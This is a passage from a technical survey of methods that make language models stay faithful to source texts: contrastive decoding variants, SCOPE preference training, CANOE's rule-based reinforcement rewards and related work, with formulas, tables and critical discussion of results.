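With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. In the basketball example, treating all other words as one, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.17, and "111" remains much more likely than "two". In the World Cup example it is only 0.09, too low to change the answer from "Two" to "Three". AdaCAD therefore does less damage than CAD but also corrects fewer mistakes. This fits Wang and colleagues' results. AdaCAD's accuracy was 86.4% on the questions where the passage agreed with the model's memory, close to ordinary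 decoding's 88.2%, but only 62.8% on NQ-Swap, compared with CAD's 79.6%.

Across four models, AdaCAD raised average accuracy on NQ-Swap by 13 points over ordinary decoding, but by only 0.2 points on the five other datasets. CAD with α = 1 gained 23 points on NQ-Swap and lost 19 on the others. For summaries, Wang and colleagues kept $\alpha_t$ at or above 0.3, because the two predictions hardly differ at the start of a text. AdaCAD raised Llama 3's AlignScore from 91.4 to 95.0 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 76.7 to 85.1 on TofuEval, a set of dialogues to summarize by topic. On XSum, the score rose by only half a point.

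*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) reports much higher scores than AdaCAD. With the larger Llama 3, for example, it reports 88.3% on NQ-Swap against AdaCAD's 70.1%. These scores are hard to explain from the printed formula, which mixes the two predictions as $p_-^{1-\lambda_t}p_+^{\lambda_t}$ with $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, so the source can never count for more than it does in ordinary decoding. If "Two" is the most likely answer both with and without the source, it is also the most likely answer in any such mixture.

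In an independent comparison, Lee and colleagues tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary passages and on counterfactual ones, which contradict common knowledge. They included *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), a CAD variant meant to avoid harm when the source adds nothing new, and their own method, Accept-or-Repair. They chose each method's settings on separate development data, which may be one reason CAD did less damage here than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

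| Method | Score, counterfactual | Score, ordinary | Wrong answers fixed (counterfactual) | Right answers broken (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | – | – |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 31.2% | 0.0% |

Among the three methods that only adjust word probabilities, those that broke fewer correct answers also fixed fewer wrong ones. Accept-or-Repair avoids this trade-off by checking the answer before correcting it. The model first answers normally, and the answer is kept if its words occur together in the passage. Otherwise the model tries again with CAD, then with a version of CAD that compares the normal prompt with one telling the model to ignore the passage. The method returns the first new answer found in the passage. The model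 also answers once without the passage, and the method rejects any replacement that repeats this memorised answer when the passage better supports another. Accept-or-Repair processes 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Simple word matching was better than an entailment model at choosing which answers to repair. On NQ-Swap, it caught 99.5% of the answers that gave the original name instead of the one swapped into the passage, compared with about 55% for the entailment model. Roit and colleagues suspected that their entailment classifier, too, accepted details it had memorised. Word matching works here because the answers are short and usually appear word for word in the passage. A summary that paraphrases or combines several facts would need another check.

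*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that all these methods assume the source deserves more weight than the model's memory. That assumption suits summarization, but not a search system that sometimes retrieves irrelevant passages. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of changing how models use a passage, including two adaptive contrastive decoders. None handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well, and average gains were close to zero on the two more realistic datasets. Fine-tuning reduces the benefit further. Duong and colleagues found that CAD and PMI decoding barely improved fine-tuned models on data-to-text generation, though both helped somewhat with summaries.

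## Training against self-made unfaithful text: SCOPE

SCOPE (Duong et al., 2025) uses one model that sees the source and one that doesn't, as contrastive decoding does, but mixes them to produce unsupported words on purpose. The resulting texts are fluent but unfaithful, and a second round of training teaches the generator to prefer the reference to each of them. Nobody has to label errors. After training, the model generates text in the ordinary way, without a critic or a second pass.

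### Making the unfaithful texts

SCOPE starts from a base model, which has had only general training, and a set of source-reference pairs. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on half of the pairs.
2. For each source in the other half, generate an unfaithful text with a mixture of the fine-tuned model and the base model.
3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference to the unfaithful text.

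In the second step, a random draw decides which model supplies each token (a word or part of a word):

$$y^-_t\sim\begin{cases}p_0(\cdot\mid y^-_{<t},x) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\ p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid y^-_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha.\end{cases}$$

*x* is the source, $y^-_{<t}$ is the text so far, $p_0$ is the fine-tuned model, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model, which is not given the source. The noise level α sets how often the base model supplies the next token. Duong and colleagues chose values of α between 0.4 and 0.6, so the base model supplies about half of the tokens, although they describe the fine-tuned model as the main one. The text can still stay on topic because the base model continues from the text so far. After "the 76th governor of South", for example, either model would probably write "Carolina".

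One of the paper's sources is a row from a Wikipedia table of South Carolina governors. It gives the number 76, the name Daniel Henry Chamberlain, and the date he took office, December 1, 1874. The mixture produced these texts at different noise levels.

| α | Generated text |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Daniel Henry Chamberlain was the 76th governor of South Carolina in 1874." |
| 0.2 | Calls him the 19th and final governor, in office from 1874 to 1876 |
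| 0.5 | Calls him "the 7th Governor of South Carolina from December 18, 1974", a member of Congress and a Democrat |
| 0.7 | Describes a Danielle Hatcher Chamberlain, senator and governor of Mississippi |
| 0.9 | Lists what look like the Latin names of species |

At α = 0.5, the governor's number has lost a digit, the day has gained one, and the year has one wrong digit. Llama 2, the model in this example, writes numbers one digit at a time, so one token from the base model could have caused each error. After "the 7", the fine-tuned model would very likely have continued with "6". The base model, which wasn't given the table, could easily have written "th" instead. The fine-tuned model then had to continue from the mistake. These errors are intrinsic because they contradict the table, while the seat in Congress and the party are extrinsic.

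Splitting the data does little harm. On XSum, Llama 2 had an AlignScore of 56.2 after fine-tuning on half the pairs and 56.4 after fine-tuning on all of them. On ToTTo, using a quarter or three quarters of the pairs for the first step gave slightly worse final results than using half.

### The preference loss

The third step uses DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for learning from people's choices between two outputs. Like RLEF, DPO aims for a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. The ideal model for that trade-off is

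$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where *r* is the reward, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing *Z(x)* would require a sum over every possible text. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the last term is the same for any two texts about one source, so it cancels when they are compared. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training can then do without a separate reward and minimise

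$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training. In SCOPE, $y^+$ is the reference and $y^-$ is the noisy text, so the way the pair was made replaces a person's choice.

At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the reference's probability by 10 and divides the noisy text's by 1,000. The ratio of the first to the second has then grown by a factor of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2. With β = 0.1, the value in Duong and colleagues' experiments, the loss falls to 0.34. The weight on this pair's update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.28, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well.

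The loss would be the same if the reference became 10 times less probable and the noisy text 100,000 times less probable. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two texts' probabilities, even if both fall, so the noise level matters.

### Too little noise and too much

Duong and colleagues tracked the probabilities of both texts while training Llama 2 on ToTTo, and found three patterns.

With little noise, the rejected text is close to what the model would write anyway. Training to lower its probability also lowers that of the preferred text. The model's output becomes repetitive, and its BLEU and NLI scores drop. Part of the problem may be that many rejected texts are faithful. The Chamberlain sentence at α = 0 is correct, so training against it only discourages a good paraphrase. Lango and Dušek's weakest critics had a similar problem, because their training data labelled correct text as wrong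 when it differed from the reference.

With a lot of noise, the model can reject the text without checking it against the source. For example, it can tell a list of species from a sentence about Chamberlain without using the table. The model therefore learns little, and its scores return to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

Between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of the reference holds steady while that of the noisy text gradually falls, and faithfulness improves most. The same three patterns appeared on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries. The best value was 0.5 for 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

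### Results against the decoding methods and CLIFF

Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mistral with 7 billion. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on all the pairs, CAD, PMI decoding, critic-driven decoding, and an earlier method that also trains on faulty text.

In that method, Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, start from a reference summary and make a paraphrase by translating it into German and back. They also make several faulty versions. In one example, an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes an owl "found dead in London", because a program blanked out two related phrases and BART filled them in without the article. Training then adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary one:

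$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)}+\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h_k^-)}}.$$

Here *h*, $h^+$ and $h_k^-$ are the model's internal representations of the reference, the paraphrase and the faulty versions, and sim is cosine similarity. The loss falls as the reference moves closer to the paraphrase and away from the faulty versions. DPO acts on the texts' probabilities, while CLIFF acts mainly on how the model represents them. CLIFF also needs more tools, including a translation system, a parser and a program that finds names.

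The table gives results for the smaller Llama 2. The first four rows show Dušek and Kasner's NLI score and the last three show AlignScore. FeTaQA contains questions about Wikipedia tables, and PubMed contains medical articles with the conclusions as references.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAD | PMI | Critic | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.4 | 46.3 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
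| E2E | 92.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| FeTaQA | 39.1 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 |
| WebNLG | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| SAMSum | 80.7 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| XSum | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| PubMed | 46.9 | 52.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 45.6 | 58.2 |

SCOPE had the highest score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was E2E with the larger Llama 2, where SCOPE's NLI score was 91.6, compared with 93.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Ordinary fine-tuning already did well on these short restaurant descriptions, so there was little to gain.

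Given data on a cheap restaurant rated 5 out of 5, the ordinary model wrote that it had "a high price range and a low customer rating", while SCOPE's model got both right. SCOPE's model was sometimes more cautious than necessary. When the table ranked a lake sixth, the ordinary model added that it was the sixth largest in Finland, but SCOPE's model gave only the area.

GPT-4 also compared the faithfulness of each method's outputs with those of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage it judged better, equal or worse.

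| Method | ToTTo: better | Equal | Worse | XSum: better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 3.5 | 93.1 | 3.4 | 43.0 | 18.4 | 38.7 |
| PMI | 2.8 | 94.3 | 2.9 | 24.1 | 52.7 | 23.3 |
| Critic | 4.4 | 91.5 | 4.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| CLIFF | 14.6 | 72.4 | 13.1 | 50.6 | 12.0 | 37.4 |
| SCOPE | 35.0 | 47.3 | 17.7 | 61.0 | 2.6 | 36.3 |

The decoding methods tied so often on ToTTo because they had almost no effect at the settings used. Duong and colleagues searched for each method's best setting, which for CAD on ToTTo was a strength of 0.01. At that strength, a word that the source makes 100 times as likely gets a boost of less than 5%. The critic's weight was 0.02, compared with the 0.25 that Lango and Dušek had used on WebNLG. Stronger corrections presumably lowered the scores. On XSum, CAD's best strength was 0.40, which was enough to change the summaries.

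CLIFF may be better than these results suggest. Cao and Wang had people compare its XSum summaries with BART's, and the raters found CLIFF's more factually consistent in 31.3% of cases and less consistent in 7.0%. The version they rated learned from BART's own low-confidence summaries and is the version closest to SCOPE. Duong and colleagues instead used the version with blanked-out phrases, which had done equally well on QuestEval, and they had to adapt it to a different model design.

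Human raters evaluated SCOPE in only one comparison. Five annotators each judged 25 pairs of ToTTo outputs from the smaller Llama 2. They preferred SCOPE's text in 50 of the 125 cases (40.0%) and the ordinary model's in 19 (15.2%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The annotators had to record a tie whenever both texts contained an error, so the study doesn't show how many of SCOPE's texts were fully faithful. It also doesn't cover summaries, where the side effects were largest.

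### What happened to the summaries

On XSum, SCOPE lowered ROUGE-L from 34.9 to 27.6 for the smaller Llama 2 and from 36.3 to 24.6 for Mistral. Duong and colleagues attribute such drops to the model moving away from the habits of ordinary fine-tuning. A summary that leaves out a reference's unsupported details will match that reference less well, so some drop is expected. But with RLEF, the share of summaries that people judged fully supported doubled while ROUGE-L fell by less than 3 points. Leaving out unsupported details therefore probably doesn't explain SCOPE's drops of 7 to 12 points.

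Part of it seems to come from copying, since Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote the article. One article reports Bristol City manager Lee Johnson's reaction to a run of defeats. The ordinary model added a 2-0 score that isn't in the article. SCOPE's model avoided that but strung quoted words together, writing that Johnson "'hurts' to be 'ashamed'" of the team's results. The ordinary model's summary scored 4.0 on AlignScore, and SCOPE's scored 86.5.

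A high AlignScore doesn't guarantee that the source supports the summary either. Another article describes a table of mortality scores for 14 hospital trusts but gives none of the scores in its text. SCOPE's summary stated that the trusts "scored above the national average in two measures", and the summary received an AlignScore of 90.9. Duong and colleagues present this summary as one of SCOPE's successes.

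The penalty strength β controls how much the writing changes. In a separate test on XSum, β = 0.1 gave an AlignScore of 65.4 and a ROUGE-L of 30.7. With β = 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the scores were 59.3 and 33.8. A developer can therefore keep most of the original style only by giving up most of the gain in AlignScore.

### How much supervision SCOPE uses

Duong and colleagues describe their unfaithful texts as generated "without requiring supervision". This is accurate for those texts, which are the rejected half of each pair, but the preferred half is a reference that a person had to write. Their ToTTo sources also consist of cells that annotators had highlighted, so the ToTTo results do rely on labelled input. The summarization datasets have no such labels.

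The choice of noise level also relies on human judgement. Duong and colleagues picked the α with the best NLI score or AlignScore on validation data, and both measures use classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. The researchers used the same measures for the final evaluation, so the size of the gains could be somewhat inflated, although the comparison is fair because they tuned the rival methods in the same way. The effect is probably small, because α could take only a few values and other measures improved too. On XSum, FactCC rose from 74.6 to 89.1 and QuestEval from 32.0 to 38.8. A developer with no validation measure could set α to 0.5.

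The references are a more serious concern. As Maynez and colleagues found, most of XSum's references contain unsupported content, so SCOPE usually trains the model to prefer one unfaithful text to another. This can still help because DPO learns from the difference between the two. If preferred texts come from a distribution $q^+$ and rejected ones from $q^-$, the loss is lowest when

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q^+(y\mid x)}{q^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

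A text gains probability if it is more typical of the references than of the noisy texts, whether or not the source supports it. Suppose the fine-tuned model imitates the references perfectly, so that $q^+=p_0$. Each token then multiplies the ratio by

$$\frac{p_0(y_t)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_0(y_t)+\alpha\,p_{\text{base}}(y_t)}.$$

Take Ann Lee again, a drummer from Leeds according to her table. The probabilities below are made up, and α is 0.5.

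| Next word | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds", after "a drummer from" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| "London", after "a drummer from" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "with", after "a drummer" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.71 |

"Leeds" becomes more likely because only the model that is given the table assigns it a high probability, while "London" becomes less likely because the base model would predict it for anyone. Contrastive decoding makes a similar correction, although here the factor can fall almost to zero but never exceed 2. The references don't have to be faithful, as long as they depend on the source more than the noisy texts do. XSum's references also contain fewer intrinsic errors than model-written summaries, and mixing in the base model adds many more such errors to the noisy texts.

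As the last row shows, if most references name a band that the table doesn't mention, the fine-tuned model will often write "with", and SCOPE will make this more likely. SCOPE should therefore reduce contradictions and wild guesses more than additions that are routine in the references.

The XSum results are consistent with this. Duong and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and had it summarize XSum articles without training it on XSum's reference summaries. Its AlignScore was 84.7, compared with 65.1 for SCOPE trained on XSum. Ordinary fine-tuning on those references seems to have reduced faithfulness by far more than SCOPE restored. However, the Alpaca model's ROUGE-L was only 19.5, so it wouldn't suit a developer who needs the BBC's style of summary. Applying SCOPE to the Alpaca model raised its AlignScore to 86.6.

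Building preference pairs without reference texts avoids the problem of poor references. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a model drafts discharge instructions from hospital notes, and a hallucination detector guides a revision of the draft. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the draft. The pairs need no human annotation, but the training can correct only the hallucinations the detector finds.

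### Other ways to make the rejected text

SCOPE controls the amount of error with a single number, but not the kind. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, control both by editing reference summaries. To create intrinsic errors, they find names and numbers with a language tool and have a language model replace them with close but false values. To create extrinsic errors, they have an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite sentences and add baseless details. The edited summary keeps the reference's style, so the model being trained should not be able to tell the two apart by style alone.

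They trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO and had GPT-4o check each statement in the summaries. With ordinary fine-tuning, 73% of the statements from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) were faithful. The results with DPO depended on the errors in the rejected texts:

| Errors in the rejected text | Faithful statements |
|---|---|
| False names and numbers only | 71% |
| The same, with one sentence rewritten | 77% |
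| The same, with at least half the sentences rewritten | 71% |
| Both amounts of rewriting | 74% |

As with SCOPE, a moderate amount of error worked best, and poorly chosen errors were no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the 77% has a standard deviation of 4 points and ordinary fine-tuning scores 75% in an appendix. Using three rejected texts for each reference instead of one didn't help.

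The gain also shrank as the models grew, from 4 points for the smallest model to 2 points with 1.5 billion parameters and none with 3 or 7 billion. Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO is most useful for small models, but Duong and colleagues saw large gains with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Different starting scores probably explain this disagreement. The largest Qwen2.5 model already scored 95% before any fine-tuning, so it had few errors left to correct.

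*RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) applies SCOPE's mixture to search systems that ask the user a clarifying question when a query is ambiguous. The source is the query plus retrieved passages, and a faithful question asks only about possibilities that the passages mention. The base model is a poor source of errors here because its text often doesn't look like a question. *RAC* therefore replaces it with a model fine-tuned to write clarifying questions from the query alone, so its questions have the right form but no connection to the passages. *RAC* sets α to 0.7, higher than in SCOPE, perhaps because this model's tokens fit in so well that it takes more of them to produce an error.

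They also gave DPO the same weight as the ordinary loss, which counteracts DPO's tendency to make the reference less probable. On ClariQ, a dataset of such questions, whether preference training helped depended on which model was used for the noise.

| Training | AlignScore | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.3 | 53.2 | 14.9 |
| Preference training, noise from the base model | 50.8 | 50.7 | 12.9 |
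| Preference training, noise from the query-only model | 52.4 | 55.8 | 14.9 |

With SCOPE's original source of noise, the questions were slightly less faithful than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the query-only model supplied the noise instead, they were slightly more faithful. Training that model required no new labels, since the dataset already contained the queries and questions.

AlignScore rose by a modest 1 to 3 points on all four datasets. On ClariQ, GPT-4 rated the questions from preference training more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 28% of cases, less faithful in 23%, and equally faithful in the rest. Kebir and colleagues write that preference training sometimes won more than twice as often as it lost, but the largest ratio of wins to losses they report is 1.4.

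## Synthetic questions with known answers: CANOE

SCOPE needs a reference text for every source, and it tends to reinforce whatever those references routinely add. CANOE, described in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), needs no references. It starts from single facts, has a language model write a passage and a question around each one, and then rewards the model in training when it finds the fact in the passage. Labels are usually added to existing text, but here the label comes first, as it did in the dialogue datasets for which crowdworkers wrote sentences to fit given slots.

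### From facts to passages

The facts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that stores each fact as two items and the relation between them, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). Si and colleagues collected 30,762 facts about 6,316 people, places and things with popular Wikipedia pages, covering 41 relations such as spouse, capital and employer. For each fact, GPT-4o writes a passage of about 150 words that describes the first item and states the fact. It also writes a question whose answer is the last item. The final training set has 10,000 questions with four kinds of passage. The first example in the table comes from Si and colleagues, and the others extend it.

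| Passage | Questions | How the program makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | States one fact directly | "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?" (Japan) |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | Links two to four facts, and the question leaves out the middle ones | What is the capital of the country Super Mario comes from? (Tokyo) |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Combines the passages for up to three questions in random order | The Tokyo question, with passages about unrelated people and places |
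| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Replaces the answer with something similar before GPT-4o writes the passage | A passage in which Super Mario comes from South Korea |

Unlike FaithEval's inconsistent documents, these "inconsistent" passages mostly distract rather than contradict, because they describe different facts.

Si and colleagues made half of the questions counterfactual so that training wouldn't simply teach the model more facts. A model could answer many of the other questions from memory. Most language models have already learned that Super Mario comes from Japan, so a model could be rewarded for answering "Japan" without using the passage. When the passage is altered to say South Korea, only a model that uses it will answer "South Korea".

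Nobody labels the passages, but the method still depends on Wikidata, which people built, and on 41 relations that researchers chose by hand. The answers are correct only if GPT-4o followed its instructions and stated each fact accurately.

### Three rewards

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three scores, each of which is 0 or 1:

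$$R=R_{\text{short}}+R_{\text{long}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

The short answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the known answer. The format score is 1 if all three parts are present and correctly marked. A program can't check the long answer by matching words, so Si and colleagues use what they call a proxy reward. They replace the passage with the long answer and ask the model the question again. The long answer scores 1 if the model then gives the correct short answer.

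Here are four possible outputs for the passage that places Super Mario's origin in South Korea. The passage doesn't mention sales.

| Long answer | Short answer | Short | Long | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario originated in South Korea. | South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The passage names the country that Super Mario comes from. | South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Super Mario originated in Japan. | Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
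| Super Mario originated in South Korea and has sold 90 million copies there. | South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The vague long answer in the second row scores 0 because the model would probably output "Japan" when asked again without the passage. If the passage had been true, the same answer would have scored 1, since the model could produce "Japan" from memory. The counterfactual passages therefore make both the proxy reward and the short-answer reward more reliable.

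Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of *G* outputs for each question (seven in CANOE), and each output's advantage depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If three outputs score 3, one scores 2 and three score 1, the average is 2 and the advantages are about +1, 0 and −1. The update then raises

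$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $w_i$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. With ε = 0.2, a good output earns nothing more once it has become 20% more probable. The last term is a drift penalty like the one in RLEF.

Unlike RLEF, GRPO needs no second network to predict the reward, because it uses the group's average as the baseline, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Si and colleagues need no human preference data because their rewards are rule-based, though they credit GRPO for this. GRPO would work equally well with a reward model trained on human choices.

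### Results on eleven datasets

Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion). The table gives results for Llama 3. The question-answering rows show the percentage of exact matches, except for FaithEval, which is multiple choice. The last three tasks involve writing longer texts, and their scores are the percentage of texts in which the detector MiniCheck found every statement supported. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on CANOE's 10,000 questions. The SCOPE model was trained on 10,000 examples from XSum.

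| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | SCOPE | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (counterfactual passages) | 49.2 | 65.1 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 31.5 |
| FiQA (the same questions, true passages) | 11.4 | 35.9 | 7.1 | 82.7 | 66.8 |
| CNQ (counterfactual passages) | 37.8 | 52.6 | 33.8 | 66.7 | 43.4 |
| FaithEval (counterfactual passages) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FollowRAG (four sets of retrieved passages) | 31.1 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 42.2 |
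| XSum (summaries) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge (simplified text) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 80.3 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 47.7 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 70.3 | 58.8 |

The average rose by 22.6 percentage points, which the paper gives as "22.6%". A large part of that gain comes from answering in the expected form. On FiQA, the untrained model matched the answer exactly only 11.4% of the time, but its response contained the right answer 59.3% of the time. CANOE raised the second figure to 84.9%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 71 points for exact matches. If every question-answering test counted any response containing the answer as correct, the overall average would rise by 16.2 points, from 57.4 to 73.6.

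Two of the tests, ConFiQA and FiQA, also resemble the training data. They come from the same researchers as the 41 relations and the method of choosing popular topics that Si and colleagues used to build it. The gains on retrieved passages and on the three long-form tasks are smaller, at 6 to 10 points, but they are better evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of text.

CANOE's training data contains no summaries, yet its XSum summaries were fully supported 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.3% for SCOPE, which had trained on XSum. With Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), the figures were 72.4% and 68.3%. CANOE doesn't train on XSum's reference summaries, which tend to add facts, so it can't learn to do the same from them. GPT-4o's ratings of the Llama summaries also rose, from 70.9 to 85.8, but it was told to rate readability and coherence, not coverage of the main points.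 In a small human evaluation, three PhD students compared 90 long texts from CANOE with the untrained model's, and Si and colleagues report that CANOE's had fewer hallucinations.

Si and colleagues compared CANOE with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Newer models have since replaced all six. The 8-billion-parameter CANOE model had the highest average, but it led R1 by only 3 points. Its lead over GPT-4o came entirely from the first four tests in the table. GPT-4o did better on retrieved passages, summaries, simplification and long answers. GPT-4o scored 96.3% on FaithEval's original questions with no passage, but 47.5% when the passage contradicted the facts, so the counterfactual tests mainly measure whether a model will answer from the passage instead of from what it learned in training.

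In separate experiments, Si and colleagues removed parts of the method. When they removed one kind of passage, they replaced it with the same number of simpler passages.

| Version | Short answers | Long texts fully supported | Quality of long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3 | 36.3 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| CANOE | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| No counterfactual passages | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| No reasoning-required passages | 63.7 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
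| No inconsistent passages | 64.4 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO (short answers only) | 60.5 | – | 23.5 |

The counterfactual passages helped, but most of the improvement in short answers remained without them. For long texts, removing them eliminated more than half of the gain in faithfulness.

When trained with ordinary GRPO, the model wrote fragments instead of long texts. Asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club, it replied "Comedy clubs". Si and colleagues left out its faithfulness score because such fragments make the measure meaningless. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy reward, because it also removed the instruction to write a long answer. A model given that instruction but not the proxy reward might have done nearly as well as one with both.

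### What the proxy reward misses

The proxy reward checks only whether the long answer conveys one fact. In the Super Mario example, the sentence with the invented sales figure earns the full 3 points, as does the sentence without it. A long answer could contain ten invented details and still score 1, provided none of them leads the model to a different short answer. Omitting anything in the passage other than the known answer also has no effect on the score.

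Copying the whole passage would also earn full marks. Si and colleagues added a length-based reward to discourage this, but it made no significant difference to the results.

One of the paper's examples shows why the rest of the answer matters. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, CANOE's model answers that a character in a television episode shouts "Opa!" while breaking them, and adds that the word often expresses joy or approval. Si and colleagues count the addition as a useful statement but don't print the passage, so a reader can't tell whether the model took it from there or from memory. The proxy reward doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because "Opa!" is recoverable in both.

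This weakness affects the long answer, which Si and colleagues recommend showing to users because it contains the correct answer more often than the short one does (74.1% against 65.1%, averaged over eight question-answering datasets). Longer text is more likely to include the right words, so this comparison is weak evidence that the rest of the long answer is faithful.

The MiniCheck scores suggest that CANOE's long texts became more faithful overall. Training on short facts may have taught the model to rely on the passage more generally. But the reward requires this only for the answer, and about a quarter of the XSum summaries still contained an unsupported statement.

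### Right answers from unsupported steps

None of CANOE's rewards checks the reasoning before the two answers. A model could misread the passage, make a second mistake that cancels the first, and still earn 3 points. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with a reward for the final answer gives every token in a response the same advantage. An unsupported step therefore becomes more likely whenever the answer that follows it is right.

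*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens in small reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. On questions about news articles, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a supported answer 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning was free of unsupported sentences. During GRPO training on correct answers alone, more of its final answers were supported, but its reasoning became less faithful.

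The mistakes can matter for other questions about the same article. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported steps, and the DeepSeek model answered 59% of them unfaithfully. The 59% is close to a worst case, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each example and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors.

Their method, FaithRL, rewards the steps as well. If the final answer is wrong, all the reasoning scores −1. If it is right, each sentence scores +1 or −1 according to whether Vectara's detector HHEM finds support for it in the passage. When HHEM rejects a sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning at that point and has the model write a new continuation. Training can then compare two continuations of the same faithful beginning.

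| Model and training | Answers supported by the passage | Answer F-score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion: untrained | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion: untrained | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Reward for answers only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

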